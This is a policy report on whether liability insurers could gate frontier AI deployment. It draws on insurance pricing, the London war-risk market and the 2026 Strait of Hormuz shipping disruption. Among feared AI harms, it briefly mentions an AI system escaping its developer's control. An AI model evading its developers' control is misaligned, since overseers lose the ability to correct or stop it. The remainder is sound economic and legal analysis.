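# Could insurers control which frontier AI systems are deployed? The war-risk shipping precedent and its limits

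## How insurance can control an activity that no law forbids

Insurance pays for losses after they happen, but it can also affect what people do beforehand. If lenders or customers refuse to deal with anyone uninsured, an insurer that declines to cover an activity may stop it, even though no law forbids it. The best-known example is shipping, where ships may stop sailing through a stretch of sea after insurers withdraw war cover, although the water remains legally open. The question is whether insurers could control the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the same way. In this report, to "gate" a deployment means to stop, delay or reshape it through the price, conditions or refusal of insurance, without a legal ban.

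Some analysts think insurers have already begun to control AI deployment. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes insurance as the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States. Judging that claim requires knowing what insurers sell, how they price it, and under what market conditions their refusal to insure has much effect.

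### What an insurer sells

The customer pays a premium. An underwriter, who may be a person or a firm, decides whether to insure the risk and sets the premium and terms. After a covered event, the policyholder or someone they have harmed makes a claim. Werner and Modlin, whose textbook is standard reading for actuaries, use "loss" only for the compensation that the insurer then owes.

Two kinds of clause restrict that compensation. The limit is the most an insurer will pay under a policy, so a company with a $10 million limit that owes its victims $30 million must pay the other $20 million itself. An exclusion removes a named kind of loss from the policy. According to a State of Connecticut glossary, most marine cargo policies exclude capture, seizure and warlike operations, and a cargo owner who wants protection against those perils buys a separate war-risk policy.

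Property insurance pays for damage to what the policyholder owns. Liability insurance, the kind that matters most for AI, pays what the policyholder owes to others it has harmed. Property damage is a loss to the owner as soon as it happens, but a liability loss exists only once a judgment or settlement makes the policyholder pay for someone else's injury. A shipowner who sails uninsured into a war zone therefore risks losing their own ship, while an AI company without liability cover risks only what the law can make it pay, which may be much less than the harm.

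Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance. *Risk Loads for Insurers*, an actuarial paper, sets out three options for an insurer faced with a large risk: turn the applicant away, pass some of the risk to a reinsurer, or add a surcharge. Reinsurers influence what ordinary customers can buy, because an insurer whose reinsurer has excluded a peril must either exclude it too or carry it alone. The market's capacity is the amount of loss that insurers and reinsurers together are willing and able to carry. Their capital limits how much they can carry, but they are often willing to carry less.

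### How the price comes about

A soup maker knows what a can costs before selling it. An insurer learns the cost of a policy only afterwards, sometimes years afterwards, and so has to price on an estimate:

Premium = expected loss + expenses + charge for capital

The expected loss is the average number of claims multiplied by their average size. Expenses include commissions, salaries, taxes and the cost of handling claims. The last term is included because premiums may fall short of claims in a bad year, so the insurer must hold capital in reserve, and the investors who supply it want a return. Werner and Modlin call this term underwriting profit and give the same reason for it.

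Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Premium Foundations* gives an example from a professional examination. Each policy produces an average of 0.25 claims a year, and the average claim is $100, so the expected loss is $25. Fixed expenses add $10. Costs that rise with the premium, such as sales commissions, take 20 percent of it, and profit and contingencies take 5 percent. The $35 must cover the remaining 75 percent, so the premium is $35 divided by 0.75, or $46.67. The return on capital is the 5 percent share, only about $2.33.

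The capital charge is small here because the losses are small and frequent. A thousand such policies would produce about $25,000 of claims a year, and if the claims are independent and all near $100, a year above $30,000 would be very unusual. Suppose the insurer instead has a single customer with a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $2.5 million loss. The expected loss is still $25,000, but the insurer must now have $2.5 million available. If investors want 8 percent a year more than the money would earn in safe bonds, keeping it available costs $200,000 a year, eight times the expected loss. An insurer with many unrelated risks like this can back several of them with the same capital, which lowers the charge. So an underwriter may quote a very high premium for a disaster it considers unlikely.

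### Price, conditions and refusal

*Regulation by Liability Insurance*, by Baker and Swedloff, lists seven ways liability insurers influence their customers, including research, claims handling and dealings with public regulators. Three means of control matter most for determining whether an AI system is deployed, because an insurer can apply them before the activity starts.

Price is the mildest of these methods. An insurer charges more to cover a steel worker on a high-rise building than a clerk, and more for a car that is more likely to hurt someone. *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (Logue 2015) compares such premiums to a tax on pollution, because the customer may carry on but pays for the expected damage. In an article for the Cato Institute, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue give the example of car insurers, who often took 20 percent off the premium for customers who chose to install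 Lojack, a transmitter that helps the police find stolen cars. Price can also restrain the amount of an activity, as when a product-liability insurer charges by volume of sales.

Insurers have firmer control when they set conditions on cover. They insure only customers who take certain precautions, and may refuse to pay a claim if they later find that the customer did not take them. Trout, who works for a start-up that sells AI insurance, reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that cyber insurers have come to insist on multi-factor authentication. Yet Logue finds that insurers give direct safety instructions surprisingly rarely, and suggests this is partly because, in most American states, an insurer that inspects a customer's premises carelessly may itself have to compensate people who are hurt there.

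An underwriter's last resort is to refuse cover. It can reject an applicant, decline to renew a policy, or write an exclusion, which removes cover for a particular risk and leaves the rest of the policy in force. For example, a retailer's policy can cover claims from customers who slip on the floor but exclude claims over what its chatbot tells them. Risk classification is the sorting of activities into those an insurer will cover at an ordinary price, cover on conditions, or refuse.

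Legal scholars describe insurers who use these powers as private regulators, and Logue also calls them gatekeepers because they decide who can take part in a risky activity. The description also applies to liability insurers, even when their customers are governments. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2016) describes how insurers that cover American municipalities for police misconduct try to prevent it. Other scholars dispute how well such regulation works.

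### Frontier AI and the claims it could bring

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is trained on vast amounts of text and other data, and people use it to write, program, analyse documents or carry out tasks on a computer. Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the models. Deployers are businesses that use them in areas such as hiring, lending, health care or customer service. A developer that offers its own chatbot to the public is both. The harms recorded so far vary widely in size. CSIS lists a loss of 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada over false information from its chatbot, a $110 million defamation claim against Google over its AI-written search summaries, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing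 OpenAI. AI can also cause a company direct losses rather than liability to others, as when the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million of its own money to fraudsters who used AI to impersonate its executives. Trout adds the disasters that experts fear, such as AI helping bioterrorists, causing a financial meltdown or escaping its developer's control.

### Four conditions for a gate

CSIS argues that for many American businesses, perhaps most, an activity that cannot be insured is "effectively prohibited". This is true of some activities but clearly not all, since people do many things that cannot be insured. Insurers can control whether an activity goes ahead only if four conditions hold.

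1. Operators must have cover. A statute, a lender, a customer or the fear of ruin has to make working without insurance a bad option.
2. Insurers can tell dangerous cases from ordinary ones. If they cannot, they may still be able to stop the activity, but they will stop the harmless part of it along with the rest.
3. Insurers have enough capacity for the cases they accept, and act alike towards those they reject. One sound insurer willing to take what the others refuse is enough to let the business through.
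4. Operators have no easy way round, such as a state insurance scheme or an insurer of their own.

Home insurance in the United States shows all of these at work, and also shows them failing. Most buyers need a mortgage, and lenders generally require the house to be insured. Many lenders sell their loans to Fannie Mae, a company the US government created to buy them. Fannie Mae's *Property Insurance Requirements for One-to Four-Unit Properties* (2026) requires a house that secures such a loan to be insured against fire, windstorm, hail and several other perils. A borrower whose policy excludes one of these must buy another policy that covers it. So a buyer who needs a mortgage usually cannot buy a house that no insurer will cover against fire. The pressure is weaker after the sale. An owner who lets the policy lapse keeps the house, but the lender may buy a new policy and bill the owner for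 it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer advisory* warns that such a policy can cost twice the usual price.

Fire underwriters can normally tell a bad risk from a good one because they have decades of claims to draw on. The CFPB advises homeowners that a stronger roof or a fire alarm may persuade an insurer to renew their policy. After a run of catastrophic wildfires in California, insurers there distinguished between risks much more crudely. Bloomberg Law's *Even Low-Risk Homes Caught Up in California's Insurance Crisis* (2026) reported that they had also abandoned some neighbourhoods at lower risk of burning.

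Houses in those places could still be sold because California has an insurer of last resort, the FAIR Plan, and Fannie Mae accepts its policies when a borrower can get no other coverage. KQED's *California FAIR Plan Announces 29.1% Rate Hike for Homeowners This Fall* (2026) reports that the plan had more than 675,000 customers, including half of all homes in some areas of high fire risk, such as Truckee and Malibu. The 29.1% increase is an average, and some owners faced a doubling of their wildfire premium. The homes therefore became more expensive to insure, but not impossible to sell. Private insurers also did not all stay out of the market. Liberty Mutual never stopped selling in the state, and by August 2026 eleven insurance groups had promised to stay and grow there, according to the California Department of Insurance's *FAIR Plan growth slows below 2%* (2026), though the department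 was crediting its own reforms.

Things went differently after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Insurers had lost $32.5 billion, and they restricted terrorism cover or stopped offering it. Bank loans often required that cover, and there was no scheme of last resort, so by Trout's account major construction projects stopped until the federal government provided subsidised insurance and reinsurance. Insurers had this power because builders needed the cover and insurers acted together, leaving builders no alternative. But the underwriters did little to single out dangerous buildings and lacked the knowledge to steer construction, and the halt lasted only as long as the government tolerated it.

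The obvious way for a large AI company to avoid outside insurers' control is to use a captive, which is an insurer that the company owns. Some of the biggest technology firms already have one.

Even if insurers can block an activity, doing so may not make anyone safer. Trout's test in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) is whether buying insurance reduces harm compared with liability law alone, given that insured people have less reason to take care. A liability insurer profits when its customers owe less, which can happen even if injuries don't fall. After some computer break-ins, Trout notes, lawyers supplied by cyber insurers have kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, for fear of creating evidence of negligence. That may save the insurer money, but it keeps the company from learning how the intruders got in. Refusing coverage can also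 backfire. If a careful hospital gives up an AI tool because no one will insure it, while a reckless start-up with nothing to lose keeps using it uninsured, deployment falls but the remaining user is the less careful one.

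## How war-risk insurers classify sea routes

Shipowners and cargo owners insure against war under separate policies, so an underwriter can change the terms for one stretch of water within days without changing the rest of a ship's insurance.

The policy that London underwriters used for over two centuries covered both storms and enemy warships, according to Kilpatrick's *Revisiting the five powers war risk exclusion* (2024). Underwriters began excluding capture and seizure during the wars of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and in 1898 the Lloyd's market in London resolved to exclude them from every marine policy.

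Two standard forms from 1983 split a ship's risks between them. Both are in the *Marine Insurance Bundle*, a collection of statutes and policy wordings. The hull form pays for damage from the sea, fire, explosion and the crew's negligence, and excludes war, capture, seizure and stray mines. The war form covers those excluded perils in almost the same words and adds strikers, terrorists and confiscation. Under the war form, an owner whose ship has been detained for twelve months can treat it as beyond recovery and claim for a total loss.

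Protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs insure a shipowner's liabilities to other people, such as injured crew or the victims of an oil spill. The clubs are mutuals, owned by the shipowners they insure. The twelve clubs of the International Group cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to the American Club's *International Group of P&I Associations*. They also exclude war. Under the rules in Britannia P&I's *P&I (Class 3)*, a member has war cover only where the club has agreed to it in writing. Owners therefore buy a single war policy for both the ship and the liabilities. The limit on each is usually the value of the ship, according to Steamship Mutual's *Owners' cover podcast*.

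War-risk cover costs very little in peacetime. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), the trade body for Lloyd's underwriters, calculated that the same rate on an average family car would come to less than £1 a year. Underwriters can charge so little because the policy allows them to charge more when a ship heads somewhere dangerous.

### Who draws the map

The Joint War Committee, a group of underwriters from Lloyd's and London's insurance companies, decides which waters count as dangerous for war-risk insurance. It takes advice from a security firm, Herminius, and lists the areas where it considers ships at increased risk from war and related perils, according to the Lloyd's Market Association's *Joint War Committee*. The Committee usually meets quarterly, according to an earlier Lloyd's Market Association page, but it can act faster. After the war between Iran and the United States and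 Israel began on 28 February 2026, the Committee met on Monday 2 March and published a new list by Tuesday, according to Marine Link's *London Marine Insurance Market Widens Risk Zone in Middle East* (2026).

"Increased risk" is a vague criterion, and the Committee explains its changes case by case. In March it added Gulf countries that host American bases because it expected Iran to attack them. In July it extended the Red Sea area after the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, declared an embargo on Saudi ports and attacked two ships within days. The Joint War Committee's *JWC Listed Areas* (2026) of 3 March put the area's northern limit at 18°N. The 29 July edition moved it to 25.5°N, about 450 nautical miles further north, and removed Pakistan from the list. By September attackers had hit more than 250 ships in the Black Sea since August, and the Committee listed nearly all of that sea.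 Part of the Indian Ocean has stayed on the list because of pirates, even though shipowners' associations dropped their high-risk area in 2023.

Some listings depend on what a ship does in the area. The March list covered ships calling at Saudi Arabia's Red Sea ports but not ships sailing past them, at least north of 18°N. Off Guyana, it covered only calls at offshore installations. The list does not distinguish between types of ship, however, so a new tanker and a worn-out freighter on the same course are in the same listed area.

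The list matters because war policies refer to it, but it binds nobody by itself. In its March circular, the Joint War Committee left the list's application to individual contracts as "a matter for specific negotiation", and the Committee has no role in setting rates. When tension rose in the Gulf in 2019, the UK Ship Register (2019) told operators that the Committee had introduced no extra premium but that some lead underwriters might be charging one anyway. A new edition of the list applies to a policy only after the insurer has given notice. For example, according to TT Club's *Listed Area* (2026), the Committee issued its Black Sea change on 16 September, and TT Club applied it to its members from 30 September.

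In practice owners have little room to ignore the list. After the March listing, *Strait of Hormuz and the Persian Gulf*, from the law firm Thommessen, advised that owners now had to notify their war insurers before any voyage into the new areas and pay the additional premium. The Committee thus gets competing insurers to ask for notice in the same places, but each insurer sets its own price. S&P Global's *Middle East shipping insurance costs rise on Hormuz risks* (2026) gives figures for 22 July from Marcus Baker of the insurance broker Marsh: 0.1% of the ship's value to call at Saudi Arabia's west coast without passing the Bab al-Mandab strait, 0.5% to pass through that strait, and up to 10% for Hormuz. All three were listed areas, yet the highest price was up to a hundred times the lowest, so insurers classify routes mostly through the prices they quote.

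### From notice to quotation

The Swedish Club's *List of Areas of Perceived Enhanced Risk* (2026) sets out the contract terms that give the list its effect. A ship may not sail for a listed area unless the owner has notified the underwriters and agreed any new terms and extra premium. Under the standard wording, an owner who forgets to give notice in advance can still do so as soon as practicable, and keeps the cover if the two sides then agree terms. The Swedish Club removes this exception for Russia, Iran, Syria, Venezuela and the listed waters around the Black Sea, where it requires agreement before the ship enters.

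War-risk insurers classify sea routes by risk, as any insurer classifies what it covers. The annual premium covers most of the world's sea. Most listed areas require notice to the insurer and probably an additional premium, and a few require the insurer's prior consent, which it can withhold. *Marine Insurance*, a legal textbook, points out that insurers are generally free to refuse war cover, or to offer it only at a high premium, however useful the cover would be to trade.

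An owner who gives notice gets a quote for one trip or a short period. In March 2026 the International Union of Marine Insurance said cover for the Gulf was available by specific agreement for a single voyage (Schuler 2026, *Insurers Say War Cover Still Available for Gulf Voyages*). If the ship goes back the following month, the owner asks for a new quote, and the price may be very different.

A safe place may become dangerous during the policy year. Underwriters cannot simply reclassify it, because they have promised a year of cover under the old classification, but they can cancel the policy. Under the 1983 war form, either side may cancel on seven days' notice, and the underwriters agree to reinstate the policy if the two sides settle new terms before the notice runs out.

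A 2022 clause that the Swedish Club also uses makes updating the list nearly automatic. The lead underwriter emails notice to the owner's broker on behalf of every insurer on the policy. When the notice expires, the cover resumes with the new list, and an owner who has not replied is treated as having agreed. The notice period is seven days, or 72 hours if the circumstances involve China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. It starts one working day after midnight on the day of issue. An underwriter that sent notice on Tuesday 3 March 2026, when the United States was at war, could therefore change an owner's terms from about the end of that Saturday.

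Insurers usually follow a cancellation notice with a new price, so "cancellation" is a misleading word. But the notice does change the owner's bargaining position, because the insurer owes cover in those waters at the old premium only until the notice expires, and then owes none there until the owner accepts a quotation.

### How a reinsurer's decision reaches a ship

The P&I clubs carry only part of their members' liabilities. For the year from February 2026, a club pays the first $10 million of a claim and the International Group's clubs share the next $90 million (Gard, *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year arranged through the International Group*, 2025). Above $100 million they rely mainly on reinsurers, in layers that reach $2.35 billion. War claims fall under separate contracts, in which reinsurers can insist on excluding particular waters. Because of the fighting in Ukraine,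 they have refused to include Russian, Ukrainian and Belarusian waters in the clubs' main excess war cover, so the clubs buy a smaller cover for those waters, with a limit of $125 million.

When reinsurers change their position mid-year, the clubs pass the change on within hours. On 1 March 2026 the London P&I Club told customers that its reinsurers had given notice and that its own circular was the "corresponding" one (*Notice of Cancellation of Cover in respect of certain War Risks*, 2026). NorthStandard gave the same reason, according to Argus Media's *Skuld, NorthStandard cancel some Mideast cover* (2026), as did the West of England club's chief underwriter, Mertens (2026), in *Notice of Cancellation in respect of non-mutual War Risk Business*. Skuld acted before reinsurers withdrew, giving 72 hours' notice because it could see their appetite for the risk shrinking and expected them to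 pull out (*General notice of cancellation in respect of certain war risks*, 2026).

The notice could be shorter still. On 12 March 2026, the UK P&I Club reported in *Extension of Cover for War Liabilities in the Persian/Arabian Gulf* that reinsurers had given it 24 hours' notice on transits of Hormuz, and it gave its customers the same. After that, a ship with this cover needed the club's approval and an agreed rate before each transit.

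Insurers replaced the cancelled cover at different speeds. Skuld's cancellation took effect on 5 March, and it was selling replacement cover by 9 March. Britannia P&I announced its own on 12 March (*Charterers' Insurances*, 2026). By August reinsurers had simplified the procedure. When they changed the terms for the Red Sea and part of the Indian Ocean, they cancelled and reinstated cover in a single notice, which Mertens passed on to customers (*Notice of Cancellation and Reinstatement*, 2026).

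These notices reached fewer ships than the clubs' 90% share of world tonnage might suggest, because a reinsurer's decision can take effect quickly, but only under contracts that allow it. They applied to customers who pay a fixed premium, to charterers (businesses that hire ships) and to some optional extras. Shipowners who belong to a club as mutual members, sharing its gains and losses, kept their ordinary liability cover and the excess war cover that comes with it.

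### Who makes an owner buy cover

None of this would restrain an owner willing to sail uninsured, but Schuler writes that ships without war cover often cannot "legally or contractually" enter high-risk waters. The contractual restrictions are easier to trace than the legal ones.

Lenders have the clearest interest in war-risk cover, because a bank that has lent against a ship loses its security if a missile sinks the ship and no policy pays. The standard wordings provide for keeping the bank informed. For example, the 2022 clause in The Swedish Club's terms allows an extra working day for the broker to forward a cancellation notice to the mortgage lender. The 1983 hull form also protects a lender who accepted the policy without knowing that the owner had broken one of the form's conditions on other insurance.

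The clubs push owners towards war insurers. Under the Standard Club's *War risks clause for additional covers 2013* (2013), an owner had to keep a war policy for at least the ship's full value, and the club paid only the amount above what that policy would pay. The excess war cover in Gard's *Additional insurances* also starts at the ship's value or $500 million, whichever is lower. An owner who skipped the war policy on a $100 million tanker would have to pay the first $100 million of any war liability themselves.

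A tanker usually carries someone else's oil under a charter contract, which can end at the same time as the ship's war insurance. The shipping association BIMCO publishes a standard *War Cancellation Clause* that lets either party cancel the charter if war breaks out between any two of the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. War between any two of these countries also automatically ends the standard war policy.

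Lenders and customers do more than governments to make shipowners buy war-risk cover. In March 2026, insurers made their offer of Gulf cover conditional on permission to sail from governments and flag states (the countries where ships are registered), so the insurers were relying on the state. In 2019, the British register only advised operators who were worried about premiums to talk to their underwriters. States do require tankers arriving at their ports to carry insurance for oil pollution, but that covers a different loss. An owner with no debt who carries their own cargo may be able to enter a war zone without a war policy, if they can bear to lose the ship. Most owners can't, because their lenders and customers require one.

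### What the premium does to a voyage

Before the 2026 war, war-risk cover for a $100 million tanker on a Gulf voyage cost about $250,000, or 0.25% of the ship's value, according to a Marsh estimate in Captive International's *Insurers cancel war-risk cover as war rages across Persian Gulf* (2026). Parts of the Gulf were already listed then, so this rate was higher than for calmer waters. By 22 July, the rate for Hormuz was 7.5% to 10%, up from 1% to 3% a few weeks earlier, according to S&P Global.

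| Rate for one voyage | Premium on a $100 million tanker | Cost per barrel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (before the war) | $250,000 | $0.125 |
| 1% to 3% (weeks before 22 July) | $1 million to $3 million | $0.50 to $1.50 |
| 7.5% (22 July, low end) | $7.5 million | $3.75 |
| 10% (22 July, high end) | $10 million | $5.00 |

The premium probably wouldn't deter the buyer of the oil. If crude sells for $80 a barrel, $5 is about 6% of the price, and refiners who are short of Gulf oil will often pay it. The premium would take a much larger share of the shipowner's revenue. S&P Global's assessed rate for carrying 270,000 tonnes of crude, about two million barrels, from the Gulf to China was $77.96 a tonne, or $21 million for the cargo. Paying the premium would use up between a third and half of that. If the ship needed separate quotations to enter the Gulf empty and leave it loaded, the two premiums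 together could take nearly all of it. The voyage would then go ahead only if the charterer paid the premium or freight rates rose.

High premiums are more likely to stop shipments of cheap cargo. Suppose a $30 million bulk carrier holds 60,000 tonnes of wheat at $250 a tonne. A premium of 10% of the ship's value is $3 million, a fifth of what the wheat is worth, and the buyer will look for wheat elsewhere. So when premiums determine which voyages go ahead, the least valuable ones stop first, and these aren't necessarily the most dangerous.

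War premiums can exceed even 10% of hull value. Lloyd's List has reported premiums of 20% in the Black Sea, above the rates of the Second World War. An underwriter who wants to stop a tanker outright has to refuse to insure it, and Baker said in July that underwriters were becoming reluctant to cover single voyages. They had enough money to do so, since he put the market's capacity for hulls at $2.5 billion to $3 billion, at least 25 times the value of a $100 million ship.

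### Pricing a war without statistics

War underwriters had no table of claims for the Strait of Hormuz in July 2026. The home insurers in the previous section could count decades of fires, but past wars are a poor guide to the next. War underwriters were still able to quote premiums, for three reasons.

Underwriters can see the attacks. The International Maritime Organization recorded eight ships hit between 13 and 20 July, about one a day. S&P Global's ship-tracking data show 16 transits of the strait on 20 July and 10 on 21 July. If those two days were typical, attackers were hitting about one ship for every 10 to 16 that went through, or 6% to 10%. This estimate is crude, and the expected loss was probably lower, because some of the eight ships may not have been in transit and a hit does not always sink a ship. Still, the estimate is close to the 7.5% to 10% that underwriters were asking,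 and anyone could have made it from a week of news.

Cover for a voyage also lasts only days, so an underwriter who misjudges the risk can soon quote a new rate for the next ship. Baker said that news and vessel tracking had let rates change with unprecedented speed. Underwriters can also cancel the annual policy, so they need not guess in January whether a war will start in June. A liability insurer that sells an AI company a year of cover has to make such guesses about harms that may come to light long after the model caused them.

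Underwriters also know roughly the most they can lose on a ship, even if they badly misjudge the odds of a loss. The policy states the ship's insured value, and war liabilities are usually capped at the same amount, so the maximum loss on a $100 million tanker is about $200 million. But this limit is for a single ship, and many can be exposed at once. The Lloyd's Market Association counted about 1,000 vessels in or near the Gulf in early March, together worth more than $25 billion, according to Schuler's report.

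Underwriters have long known that they cannot judge some war risks this way. According to Kilpatrick, the British and American markets announced in 1949 that they would sell war cover only if it ended automatically when war broke out between major powers. The listed powers were then the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union, and China was added later. Cover under the 1983 war form also ends if anyone detonates a nuclear weapon in hostility anywhere in the world. Wars like those in Iran and Ukraine do not trigger the major-power clause, since only one side in each is on the list.

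The head of the US Maritime Commission explained the decision to Congress that year, saying that private insurers could not bear the losses of a great war because they would be too large, the weapons too varied, the attacks too unpredictable, and too much value concentrated in one place. From 1952, the US government issued stand-by policies that would take effect the moment commercial policies ended.

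## Whether insurers have closed routes: Hormuz in 2026 and earlier cases

In the first week of March 2026, merchant traffic through the Strait of Hormuz fell by more than 90% while insurers were cancelling war cover and Iran was firing missiles and drones at ships. Many commentators blamed the insurers, but the insurers blamed the attacks. If the attacks would have stopped the ships anyway, Hormuz is poor evidence that insurers can stop their customers from doing something they want to do.

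### From the first strikes to December

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on Saturday 28 February. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they would attack any ship trying to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and within hours they had targeted five, according to the World Economic Forum's *How war in the Middle East is turning governments into insurers* (2026). Traffic fell by 80% within 24 hours, according to *What Role Did Marine Insurers Play in Halting Hormuz Traffic?* by Windward, a ship-tracking company. By Sunday at least 150 ships had dropped anchor in and around the strait. On Monday, *Marine Insurers Cancel War Risk Cover as Iran Conflict Escalates* (Chow, 2026) reported that three tankers had been damaged and one seafarer had died.

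The first P&I clubs to send cancellation notices dated them 1 March, effective 5 March. All twelve clubs in the International Group had sent such notices by 3 March, according to Dyson (2026). That day President Trump told the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a government agency that supports American investment abroad, to insure ships in the Gulf. He also said the navy might escort tankers. About half of the roughly 1,000 vessels then in or near the Gulf were oil and gas tankers, Schuler reports.

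On 11 March the DFC named the insurer Chubb to run a $20 billion scheme. Chubb (2026) said it would set the prices and terms and issue the policies. Six more insurers joined in early April, bringing the total to $40 billion. But owners could use this cover only in a naval convoy, and PropertyCasualty360's *40b maritime reinsurance program stalled due to lack of convoys* (2026) reported on 30 April that no convoy had sailed. On 17 April the insurer Beazley announced that a group of London insurers would provide an extra $1 billion of cover for ships and cargoes in the strait, according to Alliance News' *London insurers launch USD1 billion war cover for Hormuz shipping* (2026).

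A two-week ceasefire announced on 7 April did not reopen the strait, because Iran kept restricting passage. Iran and the United States signed a preliminary peace agreement on 18 June. *War cover available for Hormuz trades but transit challenges remain* (Lin, 2026) reported that Chubb and a group of Lloyd's underwriters launched a new insurance facility on 19 June, offering up to $200 million in cover for a ship and its liabilities and another $200 million for cargo. Iran stepped up its attacks in July. *Hormuz war-risk rates face fresh pressure as Iran-US clashes resume* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that by 2 September the June agreement had expired and hostilities had resumed.

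Estimates of how many ships used the strait each day before the war range from 77 to 178, partly because trackers count different kinds of vessel. The transit counts below all come from S&P Global's ship-tracking service. The premiums are estimates by Marcus Baker of Marsh, except the one for March, which comes from the reinsurance broker Howden Re, as reported in Green's *'The market is behaving as it should'*.

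| Date | Visible transits in a day | Premium as a share of the ship's value | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| February (average) | 135 | 0.25% | Before the war |
| 5 March | 5 | 2% to 3% (during March) | First cancellations take effect |
| 22 June | 35 | 3% to 4% | Four days after the truce |
| 21 July | 10 | 7.5% to 10% | Eight ships hit in about a week |

Tracking data has since become a poor measure of traffic through the strait, because many ships now cross with their transponders off. MarineLink's *Strait of Hormuz Commodity Vessel Transits at Three-Month Low* (2026) reports that trackers recorded two tankers on 24 August, both entering the Gulf, while the tracking firm Vortexa estimated that day's oil transits at 5 million barrels. Longley (2026), in *No Lights, No Radio*, interviewed a tanker captain who had crossed with his transponder off, often at night and about a mile off Oman, with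 no lights, no phones and a single radar. American forces have coordinated routes with shipowners since early summer to avoid Iranian mines, and say they have helped thousands of ships through. At the start of October, JPMorgan estimated oil flows through the Gulf at 17.5 million barrels a day, close to the pre-war level of almost 19 million.

The recovery has since partly reversed. On 3 December, transponder-visible crossings stood at 6% of the pre-war number, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026), and attackers had struck merchant shipping 33 times in November. But the outlet also reported an estimate that 10 to 12 million barrels of oil a day were still flowing, more than half the usual amount.

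If many ships were already crossing unseen in July, the chance of a hit was lower than the 6% to 10% estimated from visible transits, and underwriters were charging well above their expected losses.

### Who said the insurers had closed it

David Smith of the broker McGill & Partners told Dyson on 3 March that a shipowner seeking hull war cover for Hormuz might struggle to find an underwriter. Bilal Bassiouni of the consultancy Pangea-Risk called the strait "de-facto closed" because so many insurers had stopped covering transits. The Japanese group MS&AD had suspended several kinds of war policy for the region.

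Michelle Wiese Bockmann, an analyst at Windward, told Global Reinsurance that the strait was closed by risk assessment, with the withdrawal of reinsurance contributing alongside physical strikes. In Windward's account, without adequate cover nobody can charter a ship or finance its cargo, so the voyage does not happen even if the water is open. *The insurance market can now shut a trade lane faster than warships*, trans.info's summary of a report by the research firm Ti Insight, makes the strongest claim. Some ships with American, British or Israeli links were quoted rates of 5% to 7.5% or refused cover outright, and according to the report, insurers made the strait commercially unusable for mainstream traffic within days.

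During the "tanker war" of the 1980s, Iran and Iraq attacked hundreds of merchant ships without closing the strait for long. The National (2026) argues that traffic collapsed in March 2026 even though the violence was considerably milder, and names marine insurance as a key reason.

Insurers rejected all of this. By 5 March the Lloyd's Market Association had said that underwriters had offered to cover transits, and the broker Gallagher had said it could find cover for ships entering or leaving the Gulf. Patrick Tiernan, the chief executive of Lloyd's, said on 19 March that requests for Hormuz cover were "pretty rare" because owners were focused on safety, according to Bloomberg's *Lloyd’s CEO Says It’s Critical Mideast War Cover Stays Available* (2026). On 23 March the Lloyd's Market Association published a survey in which 88% of the underwriters who responded were still willing to insure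 hulls against war.

That survey is weaker evidence than it looks. The Association did not say how many underwriters had answered, and an underwriter may be willing to cover war risks in general without offering a firm quotation for a tanker leaving Kuwait the next morning. Insurers also had an obvious interest in denying that they had abandoned their customers. The American government had reason to prefer insurance as the explanation, because it could hope to solve an insurance problem with money.

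Shipowners are probably better witnesses. Three with vessels inside the Gulf told reporters privately on 5 March that they would not cross the strait, whatever cover they had, though they disagreed about whether cover was available (Carrier Management, 2026). S&P Global's *Tankers take insurance at record premiums; yet stay away from Hormuz* (2026) found at least four tanker companies, mostly Greek, that had bought war cover at the new prices but were still wary of the strait. An executive at an Asian company said the same of its own ships. However, ships at anchor in the Gulf also needed war cover, so these purchases don't prove that the owners could have insured a transit.

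Smith and Gallagher may both have been right, since they spoke two days apart. The most likely explanation is that hull underwriters hesitated for a few days and then offered cover at high prices, but by then owners did not want to sail.

### Separating the insurance from the danger

The order of events suggests that insurers did not cause the initial stoppage. Most ships stopped during the first weekend, while the cover that the clubs had cancelled stayed in force until the following Thursday. But hull underwriters could act faster, by refusing from the first day to quote for the parts of the Gulf that were already listed.

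The clubs' cancellations are a better test of whether insurers stopped the traffic, because mutual members kept their liability cover. If the cancellations had been the cause, members' ships should have kept crossing. But there were only five transits on 5 March, so nearly everyone had stopped, including the members. This indicates that the clubs and their reinsurers did not stop the traffic, but hull underwriters may have, because members still needed hull cover.

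Tanker earnings were so high that premiums were not much of an obstacle for owners who had an insurer and a willing crew. S&P Global's *Marine insurers seek solutions as Gulf shipping threats evolve* (2026) put the index for the largest crude carriers at $471,158 a day on 6 March, up 127% in a week. Seven days at that rate would bring in $3.3 million, more than a 3% premium on a $100 million tanker. Green reports quotes of $10 million to $14 million for a very large tanker with American links, which is three to four weeks of earnings at the same rate.

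The June figures support the same conclusion. On 22 June, after the truce had made the strait safer, seven times as many ships crossed as on 5 March, although insurance cost at least as much. By contrast, Beazley's extra $1 billion in April brought no lasting revival in traffic. In early May, trackers still recorded days with only about two commodity vessels, the number they saw on 24 August.

The American scheme is a limited test because its cover depended on convoys that never sailed, so owners had no chance to show whether they wanted state insurance without protection. Steve Ogullukian of the American P&I Club told Green that the scheme might have appealed to owners with American links, who were paying more in the commercial market. He said other ships crossing the strait already had cover under their ordinary war policies.

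Evidence from the ships that did cross in March is also hard to interpret. The Lloyd's Market Association said more than 60% of them had links to Iran or had negotiated its consent. Iran was unlikely to attack these ships, which supports the safety explanation. But many belonged to the "shadow fleet", tankers that carry sanctioned oil and often insure outside the Western market, so London insurers refusing cover would not have stopped them either.

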